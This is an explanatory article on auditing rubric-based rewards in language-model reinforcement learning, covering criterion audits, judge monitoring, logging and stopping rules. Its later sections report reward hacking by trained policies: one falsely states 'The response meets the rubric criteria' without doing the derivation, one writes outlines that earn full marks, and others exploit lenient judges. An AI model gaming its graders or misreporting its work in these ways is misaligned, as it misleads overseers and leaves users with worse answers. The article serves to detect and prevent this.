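Compared with RubricHub, the physicians put about three times as much of their weight on avoiding specific things, twice as much on being free of errors, and more than twice as much on disclaimers. The trained policy improved most on disclaimers, though a reviewer who looked only at these shares would conclude that RubricHub asks for too few of them. A criterion type's share of the weight doesn't show how easily a policy can earn it.

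The two sets also cover different prompts. HealthBench consists of conversations in which a referral may be urgent, while the RubricHub prompts drew on a medical reasoning dataset. A fairer comparison would have experts write rubrics for prompts from the set under review. At the clinicians' pace of 17.7 minutes per rubric, 200 prompts would take 59 hours. If the generated rubrics differ from the experts' in a way that matters, the expert rubrics can also help fix the generator. *RubricRAG* (2026) tested this idea and reports that an off-the-shelf model reproduced human-written rubrics poorly, but that its rubrics came closer to them when it was shown human rubrics for similar prompts.

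Two versions of a generator are easier to compare because both can write rubrics for the same prompts. With 20,000 rubrics from each version, a sorting model could detect a rise from 10% to about 11% in the share with a disclaimer. People would need to read 3,800 rubrics from each version to detect a rise to 12%.

Comparing the same shares by topic may show that nearly every rubric on one subject demands a referral. With 200 topics and seven types there are 1,400 shares, and some will look odd by chance, so it makes sense to start with the largest gaps. The comparison won't find a wrong dose, because a rubric that demands the adult dose for a child and one that demands the correct dose both count as stating a specific fact.

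That type is also too broad, since it holds half of RubricHub's weight. An auditor could split it by subject or by how much each fact matters. Zhang and colleagues compared 574 human-written criteria with 732 model-written ones on features including how rigid and how necessary each one was. Rigidity and necessity were only weakly correlated in the model-written criteria (0.133) and substantially more correlated in the human-written ones. This suggests that people are better than models at reserving strict demands for things that matter.

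### Checking the sorting model

Mahmoud and colleagues don't report checking their sorting model against human labels, and some of their published examples look doubtful. One HealthBench criterion, filed under listing several items, requires the response to explain a single fact, that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions. Another, filed under specific facts, requires reasons for seeking healthcare advice, which could easily count as a safety disclaimer.

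To check a sorting model, people can label a sample of criteria in pairs, as in a sampling audit, without seeing the model's labels. The sample should include enough of each type the model assigned. Suppose the model labels 8.4% of criteria as disclaimers. People read 50 of these and find that 40 really are disclaimers. They also read 250 of the rest and find ten disclaimers that the model missed. The corrected share is

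$$0.084 \times \frac{40}{50} + 0.916 \times \frac{10}{250} \approx 0.104$$

The model was wrong about 20% of the criteria it called disclaimers and only 4% of the others, but the 4% changes the result more because it applies to a much larger group. It is also uncertain. With ten misses in 250, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 7%, which would put the share of disclaimers between about 9% and 13%. (This calculation counts criteria. An audit of weight would weight each label accordingly.)

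The check should cover each set in the comparison separately. A sorting model may do well on one generator's stock phrases and badly on a physician's, and its errors would then look like a difference between the rubrics.

Keyword patterns are an alternative that takes less work, and anyone can inspect them. Rao and Callison-Burch used patterns to sort their 931 criteria, but about 74% matched the pattern for explanations. A criterion could match several patterns, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

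### Reading groups instead of single criteria

Sorting criteria into a fixed list of types can only reveal patterns that the list's author anticipated. Grouping similar criteria can reveal others, and people then read one description per group instead of thousands of criteria.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) groups similar criteria to build reusable rubrics from people's choices between responses. A program converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and clusters criteria with similar embeddings. A model splits each cluster into groups that measure the same thing and writes a single criterion to replace each group. The program repeats this on the new criteria, up to ten times. On one dataset this reduced 3,151 criteria to 711, of which only 40 combined ten or more of the originals.

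An auditor could use the same procedure but record each group's members and total weight. If a set of 150,000 criteria shrank at the same rate, about 34,000 groups would remain, and reading them at one a minute would take more than 560 hours. Reading the heaviest groups first and sampling from the rest would be better.

Embeddings can group criteria by subject when the auditor wants to group them by what they demand. A warning about overcorrection with bicarbonate might end up with other criteria about bicarbonate instead of similar warnings about other drugs. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics, avoids some of this by first identifying the capability each criterion requires and then clustering the capabilities into a tree. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the criteria within each question and then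 matches the groups to a shared list of capabilities. It allows "no reliable match", which is useful in an audit because it keeps unusual criteria from being hidden in a group where they don't belong.

Criteria with the same name can also behave differently. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) had five runs of a model each propose criteria for judging the feedback that surgeons give trainees, then grouped the criteria by how they scored the same 4,210 pieces of feedback. All five runs proposed a criterion called "Clarity", but four of these scored feedback much as the criteria for actionable advice did, and the fifth formed its own group. This method needs criteria that apply to the same responses, so it works for general criteria such as "is concise" but can't compare a criterion about a bicarbonate dose with one about a legal deadline.

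Grouping also hides isolated errors. "Recommends 150 mEq" and "Recommends 1,500 mEq" would probably share a group, and a description such as "recommends the correct dose" would fit both.

### Measuring what one trait earns

How much reward a response gains by meeting a type of criterion depends on the criterion's weight, the judge, and how the training code combines the verdicts. Paired responses measure this gain directly. An auditor takes one of the policy's responses and makes a second version that differs in one trait, such as a closing reminder, 300 extra words or the name of a product. The judge scores both versions against the prompt's rubric, and the training code turns the verdicts into rewards. The difference between the two rewards is the trait's effect on reward for that prompt, and the average difference over many rubrics is its effect across the set.

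*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran a test of this kind before any training, by editing 300 clinical answers. Naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, but naming only the topic lowered it by 0.4. When the researchers arranged the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points. The wording was unchanged, so an audit that only classified the criteria by their text would have missed the difference.

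That test used rewording alone as a control. Auditors need such a control because a model that adds a reminder may also tidy the rest of the answer. One remedy is to have the model rewrite both versions, so that tidying affects both. *RATE* (2024) used a method that allows for imperfect rewriting to measure how traits affect reward models. A simpler method, which compared responses with and without each trait, gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness. For one reward model designed to correct a bias toward length, RATE's method showed a smaller improvement than the simpler method did.

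The number of rubrics needed depends on how much the reward difference varies between them. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.10. With 1,000 rubrics, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.003$$

An average shift of about 0.009 (2.8 standard errors) is then detectable with the same error rates as in the comparison of generator versions. The next table applies this threshold to a trait that earns an extra 0.09 wherever the bias is present.

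| Prompts with the bias | Prompts tested | Average shift | Rubrics needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Whole set | 0.09 | 10 |
| 30% | Whole set | 0.027 | 110 |
| 0.5% | Whole set | 0.00045 | 390,000 |
| 0.5%, all on one topic | That topic only | 0.09 | 10 |

The second row shows the reminder bias, which about 110 rubrics are enough to detect. In the third row, the average shift is a seventh of the standard error for 1,000 rubrics, so no real set is large enough to detect it. Testing the topic on its own makes the same bias easy to find.

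Testing ten rubrics in each of 200 topics takes 2,000 rubrics, but about ten topics will look biased by chance. The auditor can retest those topics on fresh rubrics, or start with about 25 rubrics per topic (5,000 in total), which allows a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely. Either approach could again miss a bias that doesn't match the topics, such as one that affects only pregnant users.

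A set of rubrics can be right to reward a trait. Patients with chest pain should hear that they need a doctor, so a reminder to see one should raise the score on those prompts. The auditor can score the same pairs with expert rubrics for the same prompts and see whether the trait raises the score by a similar amount. The auditor can also check which verdicts changed. If adding a closing reminder makes the judge pass a criterion about the dose, the judge is probably at fault.

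The auditor must also decide which traits to test. Someone who wants a policy to recommend one company's product doesn't have to name it in the rubrics. A criterion could ask for "an established brand with local support", and the auditor would find out which product benefits only by testing responses that name it. A script can at least list names that appear in the criteria but not in the prompts or reference answers.

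Methods that describe preference data in words can help find traits that nobody has thought of. Roy and colleagues compare several, including Inverse Constitutional AI, which condenses people's choices between responses into a few principles. An auditor could use the rubrics' choices instead, by scoring many pairs of the policy's ordinary responses with the rubrics and having a model describe what the winners have in common. Roy and colleagues warn that the responses in many pairs can differ in a trait such as length even though the longer one wins only about half the time. Each description is therefore a candidate for a paired test, which may show that the trait has no effect.

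### Comparing generators on the same prompts

Another audit is to have several models write rubrics for the same prompts, then score the same responses with each model's rubrics. Prompts on which the scores differ sharply are worth reviewing by hand. *Rubricon* (2026) compares generators this way, using one judge for all of them and three scoring runs. However, two of its generators receive only the prompt, while others also receive sample responses and reference material, so the differences reflect the inputs as well as the models. In an audit, every generator should get the same material.

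Loye and colleagues ran such a comparison on the 200 RUBAS training tasks for which people had revised GPT-5.1's rubrics. The revised rubrics served as the reference. Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model, wrote their own versions from the same instructions. The policy attempted each task eight times, and the team averaged the scores each version gave those attempts. Scores run from −1 to 1.

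The table gives the average distance from the reference, ignoring direction. The last column gives the overall figure with each type of task weighted by its share of the training set, which is mostly harmful tasks. The last row shows how far apart repeated runs of GPT-5.1 were.

| Rubrics from | Benign | Sensitive | Harmful | Overall, as reported | Overall, training-set shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
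| GPT-5.1 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.067 | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.110 | 0.247 | 0.094 | 0.136 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5.1, run to run | 0.166 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.120 | 0.085 |

GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to the reference, with an average error of 0.1147, and Loye and colleagues cite this in support of using them. The evidence is weak because the reference is an edited copy of GPT-5.1's rubrics. Repeated runs of GPT-5.1 differed from each other by 0.1203, more than the original rubrics differed from the edited copy. Gemini's rubrics were hardly further from the reference than GPT-5.1's runs were from one another. Judge noise can explain little of this, because the team implemented every kind of criterion as a program except the check for refusals.

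The results are more useful for deciding what to read. All three generators were furthest from the reference on sensitive tasks, which are legitimate requests where a mistake by the model could cause harm. Only a tenth of the training set is sensitive tasks, so a simple random sample would include few of them.

### Why agreement can hide a shared bias

The three generators ranked the types of task in the same order, and their scores followed broadly similar patterns. But the human-revised rubrics were generally stricter than those from all three generators, and Loye and colleagues conclude that the revisions mainly tightened criteria that were too permissive. Comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed this shared leniency.

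Each generator's average score can be written as

$$s_g = t + b + d_g + e_g$$

where $t$ is the score that a sound rubric would give, $b$ the bias that all the generators share, $d_g$ the bias of generator $g$ alone, and $e_g$ random variation. Subtracting one generator's score from another's leaves

$$s_1 - s_2 = (d_1 - d_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

Comparing generators doesn't reveal a bias they all share, however large it is. If three generators add a needless reminder to 28%, 30% and 32% of their rubrics, they agree closely, but all three may be wrong. Models from different companies can share a bias because they learned from overlapping text or because one trained on another's output. In an audit, they also work from the same instructions and reference answers.

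The random term matters too. The average score from GPT-5.1's rubrics ranged from 0.088 to 0.121 over five runs, so a gap of 0.03 between two generators could be due to chance. An auditor should run each generator more than once and report the direction of the differences as well as their size.

Studies of judges have found similar problems. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses that scored well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another model confirmed which attacks had succeeded. Revising the criteria cut the success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement between judges barely changed (0.531 before and 0.519 after, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it was a poor guide to how easily a response could exploit the rubrics. Pombal and colleagues note that their majority-vote reference on HealthBench understates self-preference, because every judge's own model family has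 a vote. A consensus rubric from several generators has the same weakness.

Only a standard from outside the models can reveal the shared part. The RUBAS reference partly provides one, but its revisers started from a model's draft and may have accepted omissions they would have avoided when writing from scratch. Having experts write some rubrics before seeing any generated ones, as the maintainers in DoGBench did, would give a more independent comparison.

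### What each audit finds, misses and costs

The costs below are for a set of 20,000 rubrics. They assume that a model call costs $0.02, the per-rubric cost of o3 in the clinical study, and that one call can sort one rubric or grade one response against it.

| Audit | Detects | Misses | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion types by weight | Too much or too little weight on a type of criterion, by topic or generator version | False facts, effects of the judge or scoring formula, and types not on the list | $400 for every rubric, plus 10 hours for two people to label 300 criteria |
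| Paired responses | The reward for a chosen trait, including effects of the judge and formula | Traits nobody tests, and biases on topics nobody tests separately | $400 per trait for 25 rubrics in each of 200 topics |
| Several generators | Prompts on which generators disagree, and one generator's own bias | Biases that the generators share, unless people write a reference | $140 for 200 prompts, plus 17 to 59 hours of expert time for a reference; about $10,000 for every prompt, without one |

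## Checking rubrics while training runs

A rubric can pass every audit before training and still fail later, because the policy writes responses that didn't exist when the audits ran. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, each policy answered 12,519 prompts 16 times in each of five passes, or about a million responses. If a few of them earn credit through a trick that no reviewer thought of, the update makes the trick more likely in later responses. The CHERRL runs showed that it is hard to predict when this will happen. Some methods also rewrite the rubrics during training, so by step 300 the policy may be graded on criteria that nobody has read.

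### Training against a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy against two judges, a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) and a weak one (GPT-4o-mini). The weak judge agreed with the majority of the three-model panel on 82.9% of verdicts in medicine and 75.8% in science, compared with about 92% for the strong judge. Its mistakes were more often too lenient than too strict. In medicine, 10.3% of its verdicts gave credit that the panel refused, and 6.8% withheld credit that the panel gave.

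Every 25 steps, the panel regraded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts in each subject. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. To measure how much of the rise was false, the team defined an exploitation rate, which is the share of newly earned credits that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

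The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel models judge that the response doesn't meet it. If the policy gains ten new credits of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
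|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| Growth in response length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two-thirds of the policy's newly earned credit was credit that no panel model would have given. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although these policies reached higher panel scores.

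The rise in the rate is better evidence than its level at any one check. The policy writes a new response at each check, so some criteria gain credit through chance differences in wording or inconsistent judging, and borderline criteria are the most likely to change. That may be why the weak judge's rate started at 39% when the judge wrongly gave credit in only a tenth of its verdicts. The steady 15–21% under the strong judge could be mostly this kind of noise.

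It is also unclear which is right when the panel and the strong judge disagree. Medical experts labelled about 3,200 verdicts on older models' responses, and the team scored each model against those labels with macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and on fails (100 is perfect). The panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) 80.2 and the weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) 76.3, so the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong judge. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger because HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics and a different grader, showed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked there at 29.3% at step 200 and slipped to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to it.

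### Three kinds of judge error

The team collected 53,447 false credits from four runs, had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why the judge failed in each case, and sorted the explanations into three kinds.

| Error | Share | What happens | Remedy in the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The response meets one of two demands and the judge passes both | One demand per criterion |
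| Treating the implicit as explicit | 34.6% | The judge infers a claim that the response never makes, or overlooks a missing reason or qualifier | Ask for a statement that the judge can quote |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The judge accepts a related idea, or any text on the right topic | Name the exact claim and say what doesn't count |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training or between subjects. The remedies should therefore help with any judge, although the team didn't test them. Rewording the rubric may work better than instructing the judge. The grading instructions already required the judge to fail a criterion unless the response met all of its parts, yet responses that met only one of two demands still made up a third of all false credits. GPT-5.4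 was also on the panel, so the descriptions assume that its own verdicts were correct.

In the bicarbonate rubric, the criterion "Explains why the first correction is only partial" can cause the second error, because a judge may read the reason into a vague answer. The criterion "States that correcting the whole deficit at once can overshoot" specifies the point the answer must make.

When a criterion asks for a value, a program can do part of the judging. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RLR³ for questions about images. A model extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, so it can't copy it, and a program compares the two. For the bicarbonate question, the model would return "150 mEq" or nothing. The team reports that this division of work reduced false credits in controlled audits. This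 method does little for criteria about explanation or tone, which still go to a judge in RLR³.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Regrading with three frontier models costs money, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that doesn't require a judge. Their self-internalization gap compares how likely the policy is to write a good answer with and without seeing the rubric.

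At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The policy's probabilities then show how likely each of those responses is, token by token, when the policy sees the rubric and when it sees only the prompt. The gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o)\right]$$

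Here $\ell(o)$ is the average log-probability per token of response $o$. Suppose a response averages −0.60 with the rubric and −0.90 without it. The gap is −0.30, so each token is on average about 1.35 times as likely when the policy can see the rubric. If the gap later shrinks to −0.10, the policy has learned to write much the same answers without seeing the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and values closer to zero are better.

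In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, the gap stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end. One explanation is that a policy that learns to fool a judge moves away from the answers it would write to meet the criteria.

This only works if the policy can follow a rubric when it sees one. The untrained policy could, scoring 75% in medicine and 65% in science with the rubric in view, and those scores didn't decline during training. A closing gap is also no evidence that the rubrics are sound, because it measures the policy only against them. If thousands of rubrics reward a needless reminder to consult a professional, the policy will write the reminder when it sees them, and the gap will close as it learns to write it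 without seeing them.

Stopping at the gap's peak improved the panel score only slightly. In the three medical runs with the weak judge, it lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while following the training reward to the end lost 0.45–1.81%.

### Signs to watch, and what they cost

The most direct sign of trouble is that scores from a second, stronger judge stop following those from the judge used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to benchmark questions from outside the training set. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics, both scores rose until around step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak within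 600 steps.

The size of the gap between two judges is not very informative, because one may be stricter. A judge that is always ten points too harsh lowers the whole curve by ten points without changing its shape. The useful sign is one curve falling while the other rises. The team acknowledges that the stronger judge's errors could also change as the policy's style does, so someone should read a few responses before trusting the divergence.

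The second judge reads the same criteria as the first, so it can't reveal a fault in the criteria. Rubric-free comparisons can reveal such faults, and they exposed the imbalance toward inclusion in RubricHub's rubrics. They also pick up judge errors. In science, the policy's overall quality fell by 1.65 points on the 7-point scale with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one. Using several rubric-free judges is better than using one, since two of them have disagreed sharply about the same science answers.

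Response length is easy to record, and a sudden rise is a good reason to run the other checks. But no single limit on length separates good runs from bad ones. In the table of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, responses grew more in medicine with the strong judge (2.8 times) than in science with the weak one (2.4 times).

A policy can also learn to claim that it has met the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an example in *OPD Before RL*. They trained a model to imitate answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score, and then applied reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as judge. Asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the trained policy described a derivation it never gave and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. A policy trained with the team's own method, which uses the larger model's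 token probabilities instead of its finished answers, wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

At step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses. The team had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The mean score of all 4,096 responses fell from 0.83 to 0.40, so the flagged ones lost about 0.57 on average. Nearly all of the fall came from the new instructions, so the judge could evidently recognise the trick once its instructions mentioned it. A script that checked the quotations removed only another two points.

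The stricter grading may also have been unfair to some honest answers. The score for the team's method fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged just 1.7% of its responses, and the rest kept their old scores. Regrading a random sample of unflagged responses would help test this.

A phrase search finds only the phrases on its list. In another run, the larger model's instructions didn't mention maximising the score, and the policy learned to write outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote bullet points telling the reader to discuss the performance implications and provide a quantitative example, and it scored 30 out of 30. A different rule caught these responses by flagging any with five or more bullet points that begin with words like "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 the rule flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading cut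 the mean score from 0.68 to 0.36. A reviewer should therefore read 20 or 30 of the highest-scoring responses at each checkpoint as well as running the search.

In the same study, all eight responses got full marks in 41.2% of prompt groups at step 600, so the rubric no longer gave the policy any training signal on those prompts. This warning sign takes no extra grading to detect.

The costs below are for one check on 300 prompts. They assume that one judge call grades a whole rubric and costs $0.02, the same price used for the whole-set audits.

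| Check | Cost per check | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One stronger judge with the rubric | $6 | Faults in the criteria |
| Three stronger judges, for the exploitation rate | $18 | Faults in the criteria |
| Rubric-free comparison, three judges, both orders | $36 | Tastes that the judges share |
| Search for claims, then regrading | Up to $6 | Tricks not on the list |
| Self-internalization gap | 3,000 responses from the policy, no judge calls | Faults in the criteria |
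| Length and tied groups | Nothing | Short answers that are wrong |

Twenty checks with all of these would cost about $1,300. The training run needs a million judge calls, which would cost $20,000 at the same price. Developers therefore train with cheap judges but can afford better ones for checking.

### Hiding some criteria at each step

Yang and colleagues designed Rubric Dropout to make tricks that exploit a rubric less reliable. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the prompt's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same remaining criteria for every response in a group so that their scores are comparable, and draws a new selection the next time the prompt comes up. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

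The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400–600.

| Policy size and subject | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

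Dropout helped in 11 of 12 cases and never hurt at these rates. In a separate test, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, probably because too few remained to cover the answer. The team ran each condition once, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

Dropout slows the decline more than it raises the peak. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria hidden, but by steps 400–600 the policy trained with dropout had fallen to 57.4. A team that monitored the stronger judge's scores and kept the best checkpoint from the run without dropout would have a better policy than one that used dropout and trained to step 600. Dropout works alongside checkpoint selection, mainly by reducing the loss from stopping late.

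Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. The team's block version groups criteria with similar wording and removes or keeps each group as a whole, which further improved the stronger judge's score in both subjects and at every size.

Dropout, which hides criteria at random, doesn't correct a biased rubric. The team's own analysis shows that, before GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, dropout adds noise but leaves the average push toward each trait in the same proportion. A reminder criterion in 30% of the rubrics would still favour reminders whenever it is present.

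### Rubrics that change during training

Several methods replace criteria as the policy improves, on the grounds that a fixed rubric no longer provides a useful training signal once every response meets it. A reviewer then has to judge the rule for replacing criteria as well as the initial rubrics.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, apply this to questions about sound recordings. Their method, AudioRubrics, starts with one criterion for each quality on a fixed list. Each time a question comes up, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the policy's eight responses and the current criteria, proposes new criteria, and judges every response on all of them. A program deletes any criterion on which all eight responses got the same verdict and keeps those that split the responses most evenly, up to a limit. Gemini then sets new weights.

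AudioRubrics tests only whether a criterion separates the current responses. It deletes a criterion that every response meets, whereas a fixed rubric keeps it, so it can count again later. If all eight answers to the bicarbonate question gave the right dose, a rule like this would delete the dose criterion, and a later policy could get the dose wrong without penalty unless the generator proposed the criterion again. The rule would also delete a requirement that all eight answers missed. AudioRubrics limits the damage with a separate reward for the correct final answer, which open-ended tasks don't have. The same model writes and judges the criteria, so its blind spots affect both steps.

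*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a slower test. It trains a policy on a fixed set of prompts with no outside judge, and frozen copies of the starting model write the rubrics and grade the answers. On each visit to a prompt, a frozen copy scores eight responses against the current rubric, and the program stores three with well-separated scores as Good, Normal and Bad. It keeps the nine responses from the last three visits. Every third visit, the copy that writes rubrics compares these responses and proposes up to five new criteria.

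Each criterion's utility is the variance of its scores over the stored responses (scaled so that the maximum is 1) multiplied by how consistently it ranks Good above Normal above Bad. Suppose there are three responses in each class, and a criterion passes all the Good ones, one Normal and no Bad ones. Of the 27 pairs from different classes, it orders 18 correctly and ties on 9, so its utility is 0.99 × 18/27, or about 0.66. Utilities also serve as the criteria's weights. The program deletes a criterion whose utility is in the lowest quarter for three consecutive rounds. When a rubric is full, at 15 criteria, a new criterion must beat the weakest by a margin. The new criterion must also pass checks on 12 stored responses, including one that screens out criteria that mostly track length.

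The program can delete criteria that would correct a bias in the first rubrics, because the current rubric decides which responses count as Good. If that rubric favours long answers, the Good responses will tend to be long. Bad responses would then pass a criterion for concision and Good ones would fail it, so its utility would be zero and the program would soon delete it.

The results still favour changing the rubrics during training. On HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 32.3 before training, 49.8 after training with SERPO, and 43.5 after training with frozen rubrics. With SERPO, its answers across three benchmarks grew to 1.38 times their original length, compared with 2.29 times with frozen rubrics. The HealthBench scores come from the same 500 prompts that the policy trained on, and gains on other benchmarks were much smaller.

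Mahmoud and colleagues cite two similar methods. Online rubric elicitation draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of responses, and DR Tulu trains research agents with rubrics that evolve. The argument for both is that rubrics written in advance miss failures that appear only as the policy changes.

When rubrics change during training, reviewers have more to read with each pass. A method that revises a rubric every time its prompt comes up would produce about 62,600 versions over five passes through 12,519 prompts. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 5,200 hours, compared with about 1,000 for the fixed set. SERPO starts with at most eight criteria for each of its 500 HealthBench prompts, or up to 4,000 in total. Over 30 passes, ten refreshes of up to five criteria per prompt could add another 25,000 candidates, and the weights can change on all 15,000 visits to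 a prompt.

A reviewer can keep this manageable by sampling 300 versions from each quarter of the run. The reviewer should draw them as the run produces them, since a clean first quarter is no evidence about the last. The reviewer can also count the added and deleted criteria by type. If the program keeps adding demands for content and deleting limits on it, the counts will show the drift long before a reader would notice it.

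SERPO's audit protocol is a good model for which records to keep. It replays the stored responses from each visit, the active and deleted criteria, each criterion's utility, the average scores of the Good and Bad responses, and each criterion's contribution to the final reward. The audit then checks, among other things, whether the accepted criteria are relevant to the task. Deleted criteria matter most to an outside reviewer, because a finished rubric doesn't show that an earlier version required, for example, a warning.

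### What to log

The log should let someone who wasn't there recompute any reward from the run. For each response, that requires:

- the prompt, the training step, the policy checkpoint and the full text of every response in the group
- the exact rubric version and the weights that the code applied, with any criteria hidden at that step
- the judge's model version, instructions and settings, and its raw output, with a verdict and reason for each criterion
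- the rubric score, any other reward terms such as a length penalty, the final reward and the advantage
- for rubrics that change, the criteria added and deleted, the test results behind each decision, and the generator's instructions

Reviewers need the whole group of responses because GRPO compares them with each other. RLR³ also stretches each criterion's scores within the group before adding them up, so a reviewer can't recompute a response's reward from that response alone. It returns its verdicts as a structured list with one record per criterion, which is much easier to search than free text. Rubric Dropout uses the prompt's identifier and the step number to choose which criteria to hide, so a reviewer with the code can work out the selection afterwards.

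Grading failures need their own entry in the log. SERPO gives a response a reward of zero if more than 20% of its grades are missing, and without a note, that zero would look like the score for a terrible answer. Storing verdicts is also safer than rerunning the judge later, because a hosted model may have changed or may answer differently the second time.

A log of a million responses takes only about 10 GB, with 6 GB for the responses at 5,800 characters each and 4 GB for a 150-character reason for each of 26 criteria. Early in the run, someone outside the training team should recompute the rewards of 100 random responses from the log. Any mismatch means the log is incomplete or the code isn't applying the rubric as written.

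### When to stop a run

A developer should write down the stopping rules before training, so that a promising reward curve doesn't influence them. Small changes in a score are often due to chance. For example, with 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.20 in the score change per prompt, a fall of two points could be noise. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge policy lost only 1.5 points on HealthBench over 250 steps, a decline that comparing neighbouring checkpoints would miss. It is better to compare each checkpoint with the best one so far, and to test more prompts when a decline seems to be starting.

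| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A stronger judge's score stays clearly below its best for two checks while the training reward rises | Stop and go back to the best checkpoint. Replace the judge or change its instructions |
| Judges with the rubric prefer the new policy, but judges without it prefer an earlier one for accuracy or safety | Stop and repair the rubrics |
| Regrading takes away much of the score of responses that claim to meet the rubric | Stop, revise the judge's instructions and search any imitation data for the same phrases |
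| A dangerous error turns up in many rubrics on one subject | Stop training on that subject until someone has read the rest |
| The log doesn't reproduce the rewards, or the judge changed version without notice | Stop until someone has explained why |
| Length jumps, more groups tie at full marks, or the self-internalization gap stops closing | Keep training, but run the more expensive checks at once |

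The first two findings need different repairs, so it helps to run both kinds of check before changing anything. If training restarts from an earlier checkpoint with the same judge and rubrics, the policy will probably learn the same exploit again.
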